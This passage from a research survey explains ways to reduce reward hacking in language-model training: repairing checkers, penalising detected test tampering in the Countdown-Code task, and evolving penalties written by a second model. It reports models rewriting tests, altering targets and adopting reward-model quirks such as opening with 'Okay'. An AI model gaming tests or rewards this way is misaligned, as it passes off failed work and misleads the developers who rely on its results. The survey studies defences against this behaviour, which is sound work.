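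A simpler correction, which did not remove the part that raises the reward, improved more slowly at first but ended with slightly higher accuracy (98.4 percent with full auditing). So the gain comes mainly from the new information. The audits here were always right, and every accepted response could be audited. The method is not guaranteed to prevent hacks that the audits never reach, and mistakes in the audits would weaken it.

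Which errors a developer finds can matter more than how many. Li and colleagues gave a model two kinds of hack, one wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem and another that differed between problems. They then repaired the checker in one of two ways, each removing 64 accepted wrong answers. Removing the universal wrong answer led to accuracy 38 points higher than removing the varying ones at the higher learning rate, and 8 points higher at the lower rate. A developer who only counted the remaining errors would have rated the two checkers the same.

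### Penalties on detected hacks

Sometimes developers can recognize a hack without being able to recognize a correct answer. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where this is possible. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It works with two files, one for the problem and its solution and one for the test. It can cheat by changing the target or the given numbers, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

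They first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2 percent happened to contain hacks. The models still almost never hacked. But after reinforcement learning, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked in 85 percent of its sampled responses.

A hack that is rare at the start can therefore take over, and a KL penalty should help in that case. Even if hacks were as common in the fine-tuned model's responses as in its training data, reaching 85 percent of responses requires a KL divergence of at least 3.3. A limit of 1 would have prevented that but still allowed hacks in about 37 percent of responses.

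Khalifa and colleagues instead reduced the reward for detected hacks from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties brought hacking below 20 percent, and the larger ones worked better. True reward recovered and kept improving. Prompt instructions not to tamper with the tests reduced hacking faster, but the stricter version drove true reward to zero. The penalties also reduced hacking on programming problems outside the training task. On HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, the share of passing solutions that were hacks fell from 38 to 15 percent.

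The detector can find tampering just by comparing the files before and after, so it doesn't need the right answer. In the theorem's terms, the developer has excluded every labelling in which tampering is correct. The penalties are still incomplete. A hack earns at least 0.25 and a failed attempt earns nothing, so hacking remains the best available choice on a problem the model can't solve.

Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave the highest true reward of all the methods, about 0.78. This fits the prediction for rare hacks, because removing them from the data makes them less likely in the model that reinforcement learning starts from. The method requires a reliable check of correctness, but only once and on a fixed set of examples.

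### Penalties written during training

For open-ended tasks such as writing, comparing files won't expose a hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to find hacks as they appear. Every five training steps, this model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their reward-model scores, and may add to a list one undesirable habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller judge model then checks every new response for each habit on the list, and the response's reward drops by 0.5 points for each one it finds. Habits that the judge no longer finds are removed from the list.

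They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, once to act as a clinical counselor and once to write stories. The table gives the best score on an outside benchmark during training and then the final score.

| Task | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical counseling | 3.69, then 3.37 | 3.92, then 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9, then 54.8 | 62.1, then 60.5 |

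On both tasks, the reward model's own score was higher without the penalties. By the end of training without them, about 60 percent of the counselor's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The KL term already in the training loss did not prevent the decline, but Baldo and colleagues didn't vary its weight, and a larger weight might have done so.

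The new information here is the second model's judgment of what makes good writing or counseling. If that model shared the reward model's blind spots, it would miss the same hacks. In the counseling experiment, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, which could favour the method. But when a different model, Kimi-K3, graded the benchmark, the final scores were 4.06 with the penalties and 3.54 without.

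Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons in which responses with the discovered habits lost to better ones, then trained a new reward model. It was no more accurate on the test set than the old one. When they trained a policy on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits that appeared were new. The evolving penalties can respond to new hacks like these, but only after the policy has begun to use them. For example, the counselor's habit of opening with "Okay" spread just as quickly with the method as without it until a penalty for it was added.
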